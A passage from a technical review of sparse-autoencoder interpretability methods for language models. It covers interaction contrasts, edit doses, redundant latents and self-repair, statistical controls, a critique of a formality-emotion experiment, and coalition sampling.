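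|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| First | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.80 |
| Second | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 0.80 |
| Both | (3, 4, 4) | 6.40 | 1.25 |

The contrast is 1.25 − 1.60 = −0.35, so the joint effect is 22% smaller than the additive null predicts. The features are orthogonal and nothing in the model represents their combination, but each feature makes the vector longer, which weakens the other's effect.

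MLPs and attention have similar effects. For small edits $u$ and $v$ and a smooth readout, the contrast is approximately $u^{\mathsf T} H v$, where $H$ is the matrix of the readout's second derivatives. In a network with many nonlinear layers, this would be exactly zero only by coincidence. Consistent with this, *Behavioral Compositionality* tested 57 combinations of model, layer and task, and in every one the median share of variation that separate effects left unexplained was above zero, though often small.

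With enough prompts, even a tiny average contrast becomes statistically significant, so significance alone is poor evidence that a model combines two features in a meaningful way. Reporting the contrast as a fraction of the sum of the separate effects is more informative. This fraction is 32% in the five-prompt example and −22% in the normalization example. A nonsignificant contrast doesn't establish additivity. Supporting that claim requires deciding beforehand how large a departure from additivity would matter, then showing that the whole interval lies within that limit.

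Even a large fraction needs a comparison, because normalization and the later layers affect every pair of edits. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) ablated latents that seemed to signal a grammatical error and measured the change in log-likelihood for ungrammatical and grammatical sentences. The difference between the two changes is a contrast, with one factor in the text and the other in the activations. The paper required this contrast to be positive and significantly larger than the contrast from ablating an equal number of random latents. The random latents pass through the same later layers, so normalization is less likely to explain a difference between the contrasts. But ablating equal numbers of latents can still produce edits of very different sizes, and larger edits tend to have larger contrasts (see "Choosing features, doses and controls").

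## Choosing features, doses and controls

A two-by-two experiment can give a misleading contrast even when researchers follow every step of the procedure. For example, a latent may never fire on texts that contain the feature it supposedly represents, or an edit may be much stronger than anything ordinary text produces. Adding prompts in such cases only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

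### Choosing latents by correlation

To find the latents behind a behavior, researchers usually run many natural-text prompts, rank the latents by how closely their activations track the behavior, and then ablate or steer the top ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* whether such rankings determine the effects of the interventions.

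Natural prompts vary the activation vector in some directions and leave it constant in others. In general, data recorded on these prompts provably cannot determine what an edit along a constant direction does. The rest of the model computes a function of the activation vector. If we add a term to that function that depends only on movement in the constant directions, its output stays the same on every recorded prompt, and so does every correlation, probe and significance test. But the altered function's response to an edit along a constant direction can have any size and either sign.

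For example, suppose two entries of the activation vector are equal on every prompt and the output equals the second entry. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, and it implies that raising this entry by one will raise the output by one. But raising the first entry alone doesn't change the output.

How much this matters depends on how far an edit departs from the variation in the data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that variation. This was partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts per group. Larger samples would cover more directions. Anyone with access to the model's weights can do better by computing the gradient of the output and multiplying it by the planned edit.

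Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. When ablating a single latent changed the log-probability of the answer, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases and a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier tokens, and these predictions counted as misses. Probes that averaged over all positions rarely predicted zero, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16–54% of latents.

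Guo and colleagues' main example uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation. A feature-importance score called FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter of the size. They picked this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required gradient-chosen latents to have a larger effect than FDFI's, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. On held-out prompts, gradient-chosen sets had larger effects than FDFI's in 23 of 28 combinations of model and task, but the interval for the average difference included zero.

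### What a gradient misses

As the earlier example of the readout $ab$ showed, gradients taken at a single point cannot reveal an interaction. That takes the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 g / \partial z_i \partial z_j$, or the four cells, but two gradients are enough for a rough estimate. If $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the contributions of the two latents to the activation $h$, then

$$I \approx \delta_j \cdot \big[\nabla g(h) - \nabla g(h - \delta_i)\big].$$

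The first gradient estimates the effect of latent $j$ while latent $i$ is present, and the second estimates it after $i$ is ablated. For the readout $ab$ with both latents at 1, the gradient for $b$ is 1 when $a$ is present and 0 when $a$ is ablated, so the estimated contrast is 1, which is exact. Two backward passes per prompt are enough to screen one latent against every possible partner. The estimate assumes the edit to latent $j$ is small, so any pair it identifies still needs the full experiment.

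Guo and colleagues report a case where adding up first-order predictions fails. On a prompt about the language of Italy, they ablated two sets of ten latents. The summed gradients predicted that the log-probability of "Italian" would rise by 0.18 and 0.32 standardized units, but it fell by 0.14 and 0.07. When they ablated one latent from each set alone, the effect was close to its prediction. This is consistent with an interaction, but the other latents might have effects that are nonlinear in their own strength. Distinguishing these explanations would require ablating each of the other latents alone.

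### Latents that match a direction but never fire

Researchers often count a feature as found when a latent's decoder direction has high cosine similarity with the feature's direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this criterion on a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal calls a latent causally inert for a feature if it never activates when the feature is present, because ablating it then has no effect.

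In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and two of these latents were inert. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 features had such a latent, and three of these latents were inert. The abstract's figure of "up to 77%" comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 matched pairs, including pairs below the cosine threshold.

Each of the five inert matches arose because the network stored two features in opposite directions along one line and the SAE had only one latent for that line. Latent activations cannot be negative, so the latent fired for one feature but not the other. The cosine score ignored the sign and therefore counted the latent as a match for both features. Ablating the latent had no effect on the second feature, but steering along the latent's negative direction moved that feature 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the others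 on average. A latent that is useless as a factor in an ablation experiment can therefore work well in a steering experiment.

An inert latent makes the ablation contrast exactly zero, whatever the model does with the feature. To rule this out, one can count how often the latent fires at the token positions to be edited in texts with the feature. One should also check that the two features have different latents. When Bal looked for the closest match to each of 83 concepts in an SAE for GPT-2 small, the same latent was the closest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Most concepts had no good match, and only seven reached a cosine of 0.5. One of those seven latents was inert, but seven is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens.

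Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs can split a two-valued attribute among many latents, so ablating one latent leaves most of the attribute in place. Their SAEs also sometimes learned only the stronger of two attributes that both mattered for the task. Either problem can hide an interaction between features, even if the experimenter measures the contrast between the latents correctly.

### Random active latents as a comparison

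Even if a latent fires and changes the output, its effect may be no larger than that of other active latents. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that cause wrong answers in two Gemma 3 models, using eight multiple-choice datasets. They kept 55 latents that predicted errors or uncertainty and did not depend too strongly on surface properties such as the letter of the correct option. They edited each latent in five ways and measured how much each edit changed the difference between the correct letter's logit and the highest wrong letter's logit. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen latents that were active on test prompts.

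| Edited tokens | Average size of the change, selected latents | Average size of the change, random active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 |
| Final token | 0.154 | 0.237 |

Without the random latents for comparison, a reader might have mistaken the change of 0.154 at the final token for evidence that the selected latents matter there. The comparison is inexact because Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not match the random latents to the selected ones on firing frequency or edit size. When they adjusted for edit size and context, the selected latents kept a clear advantage on the answer options but not on the question.

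The direction of the effects also changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. A factorial experiment should therefore use several templates, because a contrast found with one could disappear or reverse with another.

### How strong an edit should be

Edit size matters more for an interaction than for a main effect. Suppose the readout is $a + b + 0.1ab$ and both latents start at zero.

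| Dose of each latent | Sum of separate effects | Contrast | Contrast as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

For small edits and any smooth readout, doubling both doses roughly doubles the separate effects and quadruples the contrast (the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects). A reported 50% interaction between two features therefore means little without the doses, and a control pair with smaller edits will nearly always seem to interact less.

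The natural reference for a dose is the latent's range of activations on real text, but many experiments go beyond it. For instance, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered Gemma 3 4B at every token position by plus and minus twice each latent's peak activation. They chose such strong edits to make the changes in the model's writing easy to judge, which suits their aim of labeling latents. A contrast measured at this dose would be weak evidence of how the model normally combines features.

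Guo and colleagues found that when they steered by one maximum activation, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for 4–24% of FDFI-selected latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65–74%. A latent's effect is therefore often no longer proportional to its dose outside the normal range, and this alone can produce a contrast. If a readout cannot rise by more than 6 and each edit alone raises it by 4, both together raise it by 6 instead of 8, a contrast of −2. At half the dose, each edit raises it by 2 and both together raise it by 4, so the contrast is zero.

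Two edits can each be within range and still add up to a combination that no text produces. Overlapping directions are a further problem, because editing one latent also changes the other's reading, and this spillover grows with the dose. With an overlap of 0.2, a dose of 10 adds 2 to the second latent's reading, so the second latent may be on in the cell where it is supposed to be off. In a theoretical model by Miller and colleagues, the intervention's contribution to their upper bound on the average squared output error grows with the square of the dose.

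A good remedy is to run the four cells at several doses, such as a quarter, half and all of the latent's typical activation on text with the feature. If the contrast grows in proportion to the product of the two doses, the readout is probably smooth in that range. If the contrast jumps from zero to a large value, a threshold is more likely. A contrast that appears only beyond the natural range shouldn't count as evidence about normal behavior.

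### Redundant latents

Ablation avoids extreme activations, since most latents are at zero on most tokens anyway. But it can miss latents that back each other up, like the two brain pathways for reading. Suppose latents A and B both have an activation of 1.5 and the logit of some token is

$$3 - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B).$$

The neuron in this formula fires only when A and B add up to less than 1, and it then lowers the logit.

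| Meaning of "off" | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation halved to 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Activation set to zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Ablating either latent alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the logit by three. Each latent's gradient is zero and stays zero when the other is ablated, so the two-gradient estimate also misses this pair. A researcher who keeps only latents with individual effects would never test the pair. Halving the activations doesn't reveal the redundancy either, because the remaining activation is enough to keep the logit unchanged.

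Attention heads in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern. Given a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" over "John" by an average of 2.57 logits, and earlier work had found three heads that copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes this margin by only 0.28 logits, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with these backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Researchers call such compensation self-repair or the Hydra effect, for which the paper cites McGrath and colleagues (2023).

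Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. They therefore ablate the known heads first, then rank every other head by how much its ablation effect grows. For a single pair of heads and a single logit, this change is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed. When several heads are removed, it is the sum of all interactions, of any order, that link the candidate to the removed heads.

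This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model (50% would be chance). The method applies equally to latents. It needs only one extra ablation per candidate, but the researcher has to know what to remove first.

### Backups or counterweights

Self-repair may come from components that were already active before the ablation, rather than from a backup that switches on after damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these components oppose a signal in the intact model, and that removing the signal only ends the opposition.

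Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' activations along a scale where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Setting a neuron's activation to zero or to its average puts it at some other point on this scale, and that point varies from prompt to prompt.

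The contributions of later components changed roughly linearly with the signal between doses of +1 and −1, then leveled off beyond −1. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those changed in the opposite direction to the signal. In the GPT-2 name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the same pattern. This suggests that those heads, at least, oppose the signal all the time rather than staying inactive until it falls below some level, although another smooth curve might have fitted as well as a straight line.

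Proportional compensation can produce an interaction contrast in a completely linear model. Suppose a component contributes $c$ to the output, with $c = 1$ normally, and a later component contributes $0.6(1 - c)$. The later component contributes nothing normally and $0.6$ when the first is removed ($c = 0$), so it looks like a dormant backup.

| Method of removal | Both present | Later one removed | First one removed | Both removed | Contrast |
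|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the component's output to zero | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Subtract its contribution from the unedited run | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Setting outputs to zero tests whether the behavior persists without both components, while subtracting fixed contributions tests whether the rest of the model combines them nonlinearly, and here it does not. So the superadditive damage in Gong and colleagues' experiment is good evidence of redundancy but weaker evidence of a nonlinear computation. This problem doesn't arise for two latents in the same layer, because editing one cannot change the other before the other is edited.

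Self-repair can also change with the number of components removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more heads were removed, the net response of the backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copying lost almost all of their strength. A contrast for two heads therefore does not reliably predict what happens when ten are removed.

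Researchers can separate a component's direct effect from the compensation by holding later components at their values from the unedited run. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and froze the backup heads in this way, the margin fell sharply. Researchers reporting a joint ablation should state which later components were allowed to change.

### A set of controls

| Control | Explanation it tests |
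|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any pair of edits this large would give the same contrast |
| Matched active latents | Any pair of latents this active would give it |
| Linear-only dictionary | The result doesn't depend on the dictionary's product terms |
| Held-out prompts | The search picked out chance variation |
| Correction for the number of pairs searched | Some pairs always pass a significance test by luck |

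Random directions show how much of a contrast comes from normalization and other steps that affect every edit. The two random directions should have the same angle between them as the original pair, since that angle determines the length of the joint edit. Scaled differences between real activations, which Lee and Heimersheim used to judge SAE errors, are a stricter control than evenly distributed directions.

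Matched latents should resemble the originals in layer, activation frequency, edit size and, if possible, the size of their separate effects. Frequency alone can make a large difference. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested latents chosen by another method, these changed the final-token margin by 1.76, about eleven times as much as the latents they had selected themselves. But the median latent in the other method's group was active in 58% of cases, compared with about 0.13% in their own.

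Gong and colleagues' matched controls are a good model. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 closest to the true set in damage to task performance, change in the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, which ranked above other heads only 40% of the time, so the strength of the disturbance doesn't explain the original result. Random rotations of the latents' coordinates are a related control for when there are many latents (see "Testing many features at once").

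When the latents come from a dictionary with product terms, the linear-only control is to train the same dictionary without those terms, select latents by the same rule and repeat the experiment. If the contrast is just as large, the language model may still combine the features nonlinearly, but the product terms were not needed to detect this.

The researcher should choose the latents, doses and expected sign on one set of prompts and measure the contrast on held-out prompts, because a search tends to select pairs whose estimates are large by chance. Suppose 1,000 pairs have a true contrast of zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.14. The largest estimate will typically be around 0.45, which could be mistaken for a real interaction, but estimates for the same pair on new prompts will average zero. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation.

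The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of latents. With 200 latents there are 19,900 pairs, and if no pair interacts, about 995 will still be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false positive but can miss real effects. Guo and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. All results up to that rank pass. With 1,000 tests, a single small p-value passes only if it is at most 0.00005, but if 20 p-values are at most 0.001, all 20 pass. The number of tests has to include every layer, dose and readout the researcher tried, because each additional attempt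 makes a false positive more likely.

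## The formality and emotion experiment

Claflin changed one unit in the nonlinear part of a dictionary, left the linear part alone, and measured the language model's output. Claflin reports a significant interaction between formality and emotion, but the two factors in that analysis are categories of output words. An edit along one fixed direction can produce the same pattern without combining any features.

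### From 50,000 latents to one

The experiment used Claflin's sequential pipeline on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. The pipeline's first SAE has 50,000 latents, called primary latents here. The second SAE has 7,500 secondary latents and was trained on the factorization machine's internal vectors just before the ReLU. A secondary latent can depend on many products at once, so the design does not tie it to a particular pair of primary latents.

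To find a primary latent for each concept, Claflin had Google's Gemini model generate texts with and without the concept, then used a t-test to find the latent whose activation differed most between the two sets. This gave latent 21607 for emotion and latent 21781 for formality. Claflin then ranked the secondary latents by how much their activation varied across four types of text: formal or informal, and emotional or neutral. Latent 4022 showed the clearest differences. Latent 2020 was the most active on formal emotional texts, but Claflin reports weaker interaction effects for it.

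An analysis of variance (ANOVA) tested these differences by comparing the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. For latent 4022, the ratio of the two, *F*, was 26.72, with a p-value of 2.85 × 10⁻⁹. A Bonferroni correction for searching all 7,500 secondary latents would raise the p-value only to about 0.00002, so latent 4022 almost certainly responded differently to the four sets of texts.

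It may not have responded to a combination of formality and emotion, though. With four groups, an ANOVA can test whether any of the averages differ, which involves three independent comparisons, or whether the interaction contrast differs from zero, which involves one. With a single comparison, an *F* of 26.72 cannot have a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, however many texts there are. The reported value is some 80 times smaller, but it matches an overall comparison of four groups with 40 texts in total. The *F* of 26.72 therefore seems to come from the overall comparison, which can't distinguish between two latents like these invented ones:

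| Type of text | Latent for emotion | Latent for informal emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Formal, emotional | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Informal, neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Informal, emotional | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 0.4 |
| *F* with ten texts per type and a standard deviation of 0.1 | 53 | 40 |

The latent with no interaction has the larger *F*. Claflin doesn't report the average activation of latent 4022 for each type of text, which would be enough to calculate its contrast.

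### Four sets of words

To test whether latent 4022 affects the output, Claflin next clamped it at −4, 0 and 4 times a reference activation and measured the change in the logits of twelve words that Gemini had supplied beforehand. The changes in the last column of this table are invented.

| Word set | Words | Change in logit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, low emotion | perhaps, therefore, consequently | 0.1 |
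| Formal, high emotion | profoundly, devastated, extraordinary | 0.1 |
| Casual, low emotion | yeah, basically, whatever | 0.1 |
| Casual, high emotion | totally, literally, absolutely | 0.5 |

The ANOVA of the logits used the formality and emotion of these output words as factors, not the formality and emotion of the input texts. The experimenter changed only the activation of latent 4022, so this was an intervention on one variable with four readouts.

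One linear direction is enough to make the four readouts unequal. Suppose the edit changes the model's final normalized vector by $\Delta$. The logit of a word $w$ then changes by $e_w \cdot \Delta$, where $e_w$ contains the model's output weights for that word. If $\bar e$ is the average of these weights over a word set, the interaction contrast is

$$I = \big(\bar e_{\text{casual, high}} - \bar e_{\text{casual, low}} - \bar e_{\text{formal, high}} + \bar e_{\text{formal, low}}\big) \cdot \Delta.$$

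The vector in parentheses depends only on the choice of words, so the contrast is nonzero unless $\Delta$ is orthogonal to it.

In the invented example, the contrast is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Any direction that promotes "totally", "literally" and "absolutely" more than the other nine words can produce this contrast. Adding that direction to the final vector would give the same contrast on a plumbing manual as on an angry letter. Doubling the edit would double all four changes, and therefore the contrast.

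The actual result looks similar. According to Claflin, the interaction came mainly from the casual, high-emotion words, which moved in the opposite direction to the rest. This is also the only set in which every word can be used as an intensifier, as in "totally wrong". A direction that promotes or suppresses intensifiers would affect these words differently from the rest, however the model handles formality and emotion.

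The test can also miss a latent that combines the two concepts. A latent that fires only on informal emotional texts might raise all four word sets equally, and the contrast would then be zero.

Claflin described "significant interaction effects" in the abstract of the 2025 preprint. The AAAI paper calls them "significant nonlinear interaction effects", although the numbers are the same. The analysis doesn't support adding "nonlinear", since a purely linear edit could pass the same test.

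### Why the interaction appears at a clamp of zero

For the interaction between the word categories, Claflin reports *F* = 5.06 and p = 0.027. This is apparently the result for the clamp at −4, which has the same p-value. The other clamps gave similar p-values but effects of very different sizes. The effects are presumably measured in logits, though neither version of the paper specifies the unit.

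| Clamp | p-value | Size of the interaction | Distance from 1 | Size divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.0273 | 0.0007 | 5 | 0.00014 |
| 0 | 0.0257 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00010 |
| 4 | 0.0397 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0.00013 |

An interaction at a clamp of 0 looks odd because a latent with no activation contributes nothing. The baseline probably explains it. Claflin plots differences from a baseline but doesn't define it. It can't be the run with the clamp at 0, because every difference there would be zero. It is also unlikely to be the model with its original activations, because each difference would then include the dictionary's whole reconstruction error, which would probably be much larger than an effect of 0.0001.

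The last column of the table suggests that a clamp of 1 is the baseline, where latent 4022 has its ordinary activation. If so, a clamp of 0 is an ablation, and the interaction there is the effect of removing the latent. The sizes are roughly proportional to the distance from 1, as they would be if the output responded linearly to the latent. This is only an inference, because the sizes are rounded to one digit and there are only three clamps.

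A linear response would also explain why the p-values are so similar. If a stronger edit multiplies every logit change by the same number, it scales the differences between word sets and the variation within them equally, so *F* stays the same. The three significant results should then count as only one confirmation.

### Less than a thousandth of a logit

The largest interaction is 0.0007. Raising a word's logit by that much would increase its probability from 10% to about 10.006%. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited random active latents in the Gemma 3 models, a logit margin changed by at least 0.135 on average, almost 200 times as much. However, the two experiments used different models, edits and readouts.

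A small effect is unsurprising because the nonlinear part supplied only 4.5% of the factorization machine's correction, and latent 4022 is one of thousands of units that describe that part. Small effects can be real, but rounding matters at this scale. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, more than ten times the largest interaction. Claflin doesn't state the numerical precision, so a repeat should use at least 32 bits.

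### Texts, words and the number of tests

Neither version of the paper gives the number of texts in the logit analysis or explains what counted as one observation. An *F* of 5.06 with a p-value of 0.027 implies roughly 75 to 120 observations. There would be 80, for example, if each of 20 texts contributed one average for each of the four word sets. The ANOVA would then have to account for repeated measurements, because changes measured on the same text are not independent.

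Using more texts would not fix the problems with the word list. An edit that adds nearly the same vector to every text will change the twelve logits in nearly the same way each time. The p-value will therefore shrink with more texts, even if the result depends on one unusual word. Each category has only three words, and they differ in more than formality and emotion. For instance, "devastated" and "profoundly" rarely fit the same place in a sentence. A claim about formal or emotional vocabulary in general would need many more words, and the analysis would have to treat them as a sample of that vocabulary.

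Claflin reports ranking the 7,500 latents using activations, so the search didn't directly select latent 4022 for its effect on the logits. If it had, chance could easily explain the logit result, because about 200 of 7,500 latents with no effect would have a p-value of 0.027 or less. But Claflin also tested other secondary latents and doesn't say how many. With just two tests, a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 0.054, above the usual threshold.

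The main comparison was latent 1113, which was active on the texts, but its activation did not differ significantly between the four types (*F* = 0.022, p = 0.996). Clamping it produced no significant interaction in the logits (all p > 0.18). Claflin takes this as a sign that the effect is specific to certain latents.

A significant result for one latent and a nonsignificant result for another do not show that the two differ. The interaction for latent 4022 was about 2.25 standard errors from zero. If the estimate for latent 1113 were exactly zero, with an independent standard error of the same size, the difference between the two would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.11), because its standard error would be √2 times as large. The two latents may still differ, but testing that requires comparing their effects directly, with edits of similar size.

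### The replies in the paper

The linear control is the strongest reply Claflin could give to the objection that any edit could produce the pattern. Clamping the linear part of the factorization machine produced no interaction between the word categories, which the paper describes as expected.

The formula for the contrast shows that a linear edit can produce an interaction but doesn't have to, because the result depends on the edit's direction and its size relative to the noise. The linear control pushed the activation in a different direction from latent 4022, so its failure to produce the pattern is evidence about that direction. Claflin reports no effect size or p-value for this control. A closer control would add the same vector that clamping latent 4022 adds, but without the factorization machine. On any one text, the later layers would then receive identical activations and produce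 identical logits, so we cannot tell from the logits alone whether a product of features generated the vector.

Claflin also points to the selectivity of the secondary latents. Most were inactive on texts that activated the primary emotion latent, and latent 4022 was one of the few that responded strongly. The distribution for the formality latent was very similar. This is good evidence that the secondary latents respond to some texts more than others, but any sparse dictionary would probably show this pattern, with or without products.

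Claflin is fairly open about these limits, calling the controls "not exhaustive" and claiming only that they indicate some specificity. The wording also became more cautious between versions. Claflin wrote in the preprint that the other secondary latents showed no interaction effects, but wrote in the AAAI paper only that not all of them had significant ones.

Claflin also acknowledges that nobody knows what the secondary latents represent. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most, but for the secondary latents this method kept returning the word "that" and closing parentheses. Claflin suggests that these latents encode relationships too subtle for the method to detect. He also says that OpenLLaMA-3B's output was too unreliable for some approaches, even with the primary SAE alone.

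A simpler possibility is that a latent tracks parentheses and the word "that" at the start of clauses, which both tend to be more common in formal English than in casual English. Such a latent would distinguish formal from informal texts without representing how formality and emotion combine. This would be easy to check by counting these tokens in the four sets of texts.

### A repeat that would decide the matter

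No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment. A useful first step would require running the language model only through layer 16. One could take texts on which the primary latents for emotion and formality are both active, switch each latent on and off in the input to the factorization machine, and calculate the weighted sum that determines latent 4022's activation. The interaction contrast in this sum across the four combinations comes only from the product of the two primary latents, because their separate contributions, including any squares, cancel. A contrast near zero would mean that latent 4022 doesn't combine this pair.

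The full test needs the three-way term, with formality and emotion as properties of the text. If each unit of latent 4022's activation $z$ changes a readout by about $k$, as the nearly linear response suggests, then clamping it at zero gives

$$T = I_{\text{free}} - I_{\text{clamped}} \approx k\,(z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}),$$

where the subscripts show whether the text is informal and whether it is emotional. A latent that responds only to emotion has a three-way term of about zero, however strongly it affects the output. The clamp must fix the activation at the same value in all four texts. Multiplying each text's own activation by −4 or 4 would preserve the latent's dependence on the text, so zero is the only one of the three settings that is certain to remove it.

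The experiment could then run as follows.

1. Register the latent, the readout, the expected sign and the smallest effect that would matter before measuring any outputs. If the original weights are unavailable, choose a new latent on separate texts by the contrast in its activation, since the number 4022 means nothing in a retrained SAE.
2. Write several hundred short situations, each in four versions that end with the same words, so that the next word has the same role in all of them.
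3. Run every version with the latent free and with it clamped at zero. Use the same logit difference in all eight cells, based on long lists of words matched for frequency and part of speech.
4. Average the three-way term over the situations and report its 95% interval.

The emotional texts need particular care, because a latent that seems to represent anger may only detect the word "furious". *A Keyword-Free Clinical Stimulus Battery for Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion* (2026) provides 480 items designed to avoid this confusion. A researcher would still have to write formal and informal versions of each item.

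If the true effect is as large as Claflin reported, an exact repeat would reach significance only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 90% would take roughly twice as many observations, or roughly eight times as many if the true effect is half that size. The three-way term may vary more between texts, so the final number should come from a small pilot study.

Two controls matter most. The first tests whether the later layers alone could produce the three-way term. It averages the vectors that ablating latent 4022 removes from the activations across all the texts, then subtracts this average from every text's activations, so the edit no longer depends on what the text contains. The second control repeats the experiment on 199 secondary latents with similar activity and edit sizes. If none of the 200 latents were special, latent 4022 would have a 1 in 200 chance of having the largest three-way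 term.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The clamp changes the word sets unequally, but the three-way term is near zero | Latent 4022 adds a direction that favors some words |
| The averaged vector gives a similar three-way term | Later layers respond to the same edit differently in different texts |
| Most of the matched latents give a similar three-way term | The effect is common among secondary latents and not specific to 4022 |
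| The three-way term is much larger for latent 4022 than for either control | Latent 4022 carries part of the interaction between formality and emotion |

Even the last result would not show that the dictionary needs its nonlinear part. An ordinary SAE might have a latent for casual emotional writing that carries the same interaction. The researcher should therefore train an SAE of equal size, choose a latent by the same rule and run the same eight cells. The factorization machine would have an advantage only if its latent carried clearly more of the interaction than the best SAE latent.

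## Testing many features at once

Testing every combination of two latents takes four runs of the model per prompt, and each further latent doubles the number. An explanation that names 16 latents has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, so a thousand prompts would take 65.5 million runs. Ablating only each latent and each of the 120 pairs takes far fewer, at 137 runs per prompt including the unedited one. But this measures each pair's contrast with the other 14 latents in place, so it can't show what happens when many latents are missing.

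### Sampling coalitions

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, published in October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala run a random sample of the combinations instead. For each prompt, they select the 16 most active latents at one token position. A coalition $S$ is the subset of these latents that they keep, and they subtract the contributions of the rest:

$$h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i.$$

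The reconstruction error and all unselected latents stay in the activation, so keeping all 16 latents gives the original vector. Running the rest of the model then gives a readout $g(S)$, usually a difference between two logits.

Each prompt gets 384 random coalitions, with a fair coin deciding whether each latent stays. Two models are fit by least squares to 256 of these coalitions. The first-order model has a constant and one coefficient per latent, 17 coefficients in all. The pairwise model adds a coefficient for each pair of latents, which brings the total to 137. Both models then predict the readout for the other 128 coalitions. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) is the mean squared error of these predictions divided by the variance of the readout. It is written SAR₁ for the first-order model and SAR₂ for the pairwise model.

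Held-out testing is needed because a model with 137 coefficients could fit 137 runs perfectly, whatever the language model does. But held-out residuals are too large, because the fitted coefficients are inexact. By a standard approximation for least squares, fitting $q$ coefficients to $n$ runs multiplies the held-out error by about $1 + q/(n - q - 1)$, which is 1.07 for the first-order model and 2.2 for the pairwise one. Ma, Mei and Sala also fitted the pairwise model to 160, 192 and 224 runs, and its residuals were 3.4, 1.7 and 1.2 times as large as with 256. These ratios are close to the 3.3, 1.6 and 1.2 that the approximation gives, so the true pairwise residuals are probably about half the reported ones.

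### From contrasts to variance

Here is the calculation for two latents, with invented readouts.

| Latents kept | Readout | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Both | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

The interaction contrast is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. But the best additive fit misses each of the four readouts by only a quarter of the contrast, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance of the readouts is 1.1875, so SAR₁ is only about 0.053. An interaction that is obvious in a two-by-two table can therefore account for a small share of the variance.

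The same arithmetic holds for any number of latents. If $V$ is the variance of the readout over all coalitions, Ma, Mei and Sala prove that

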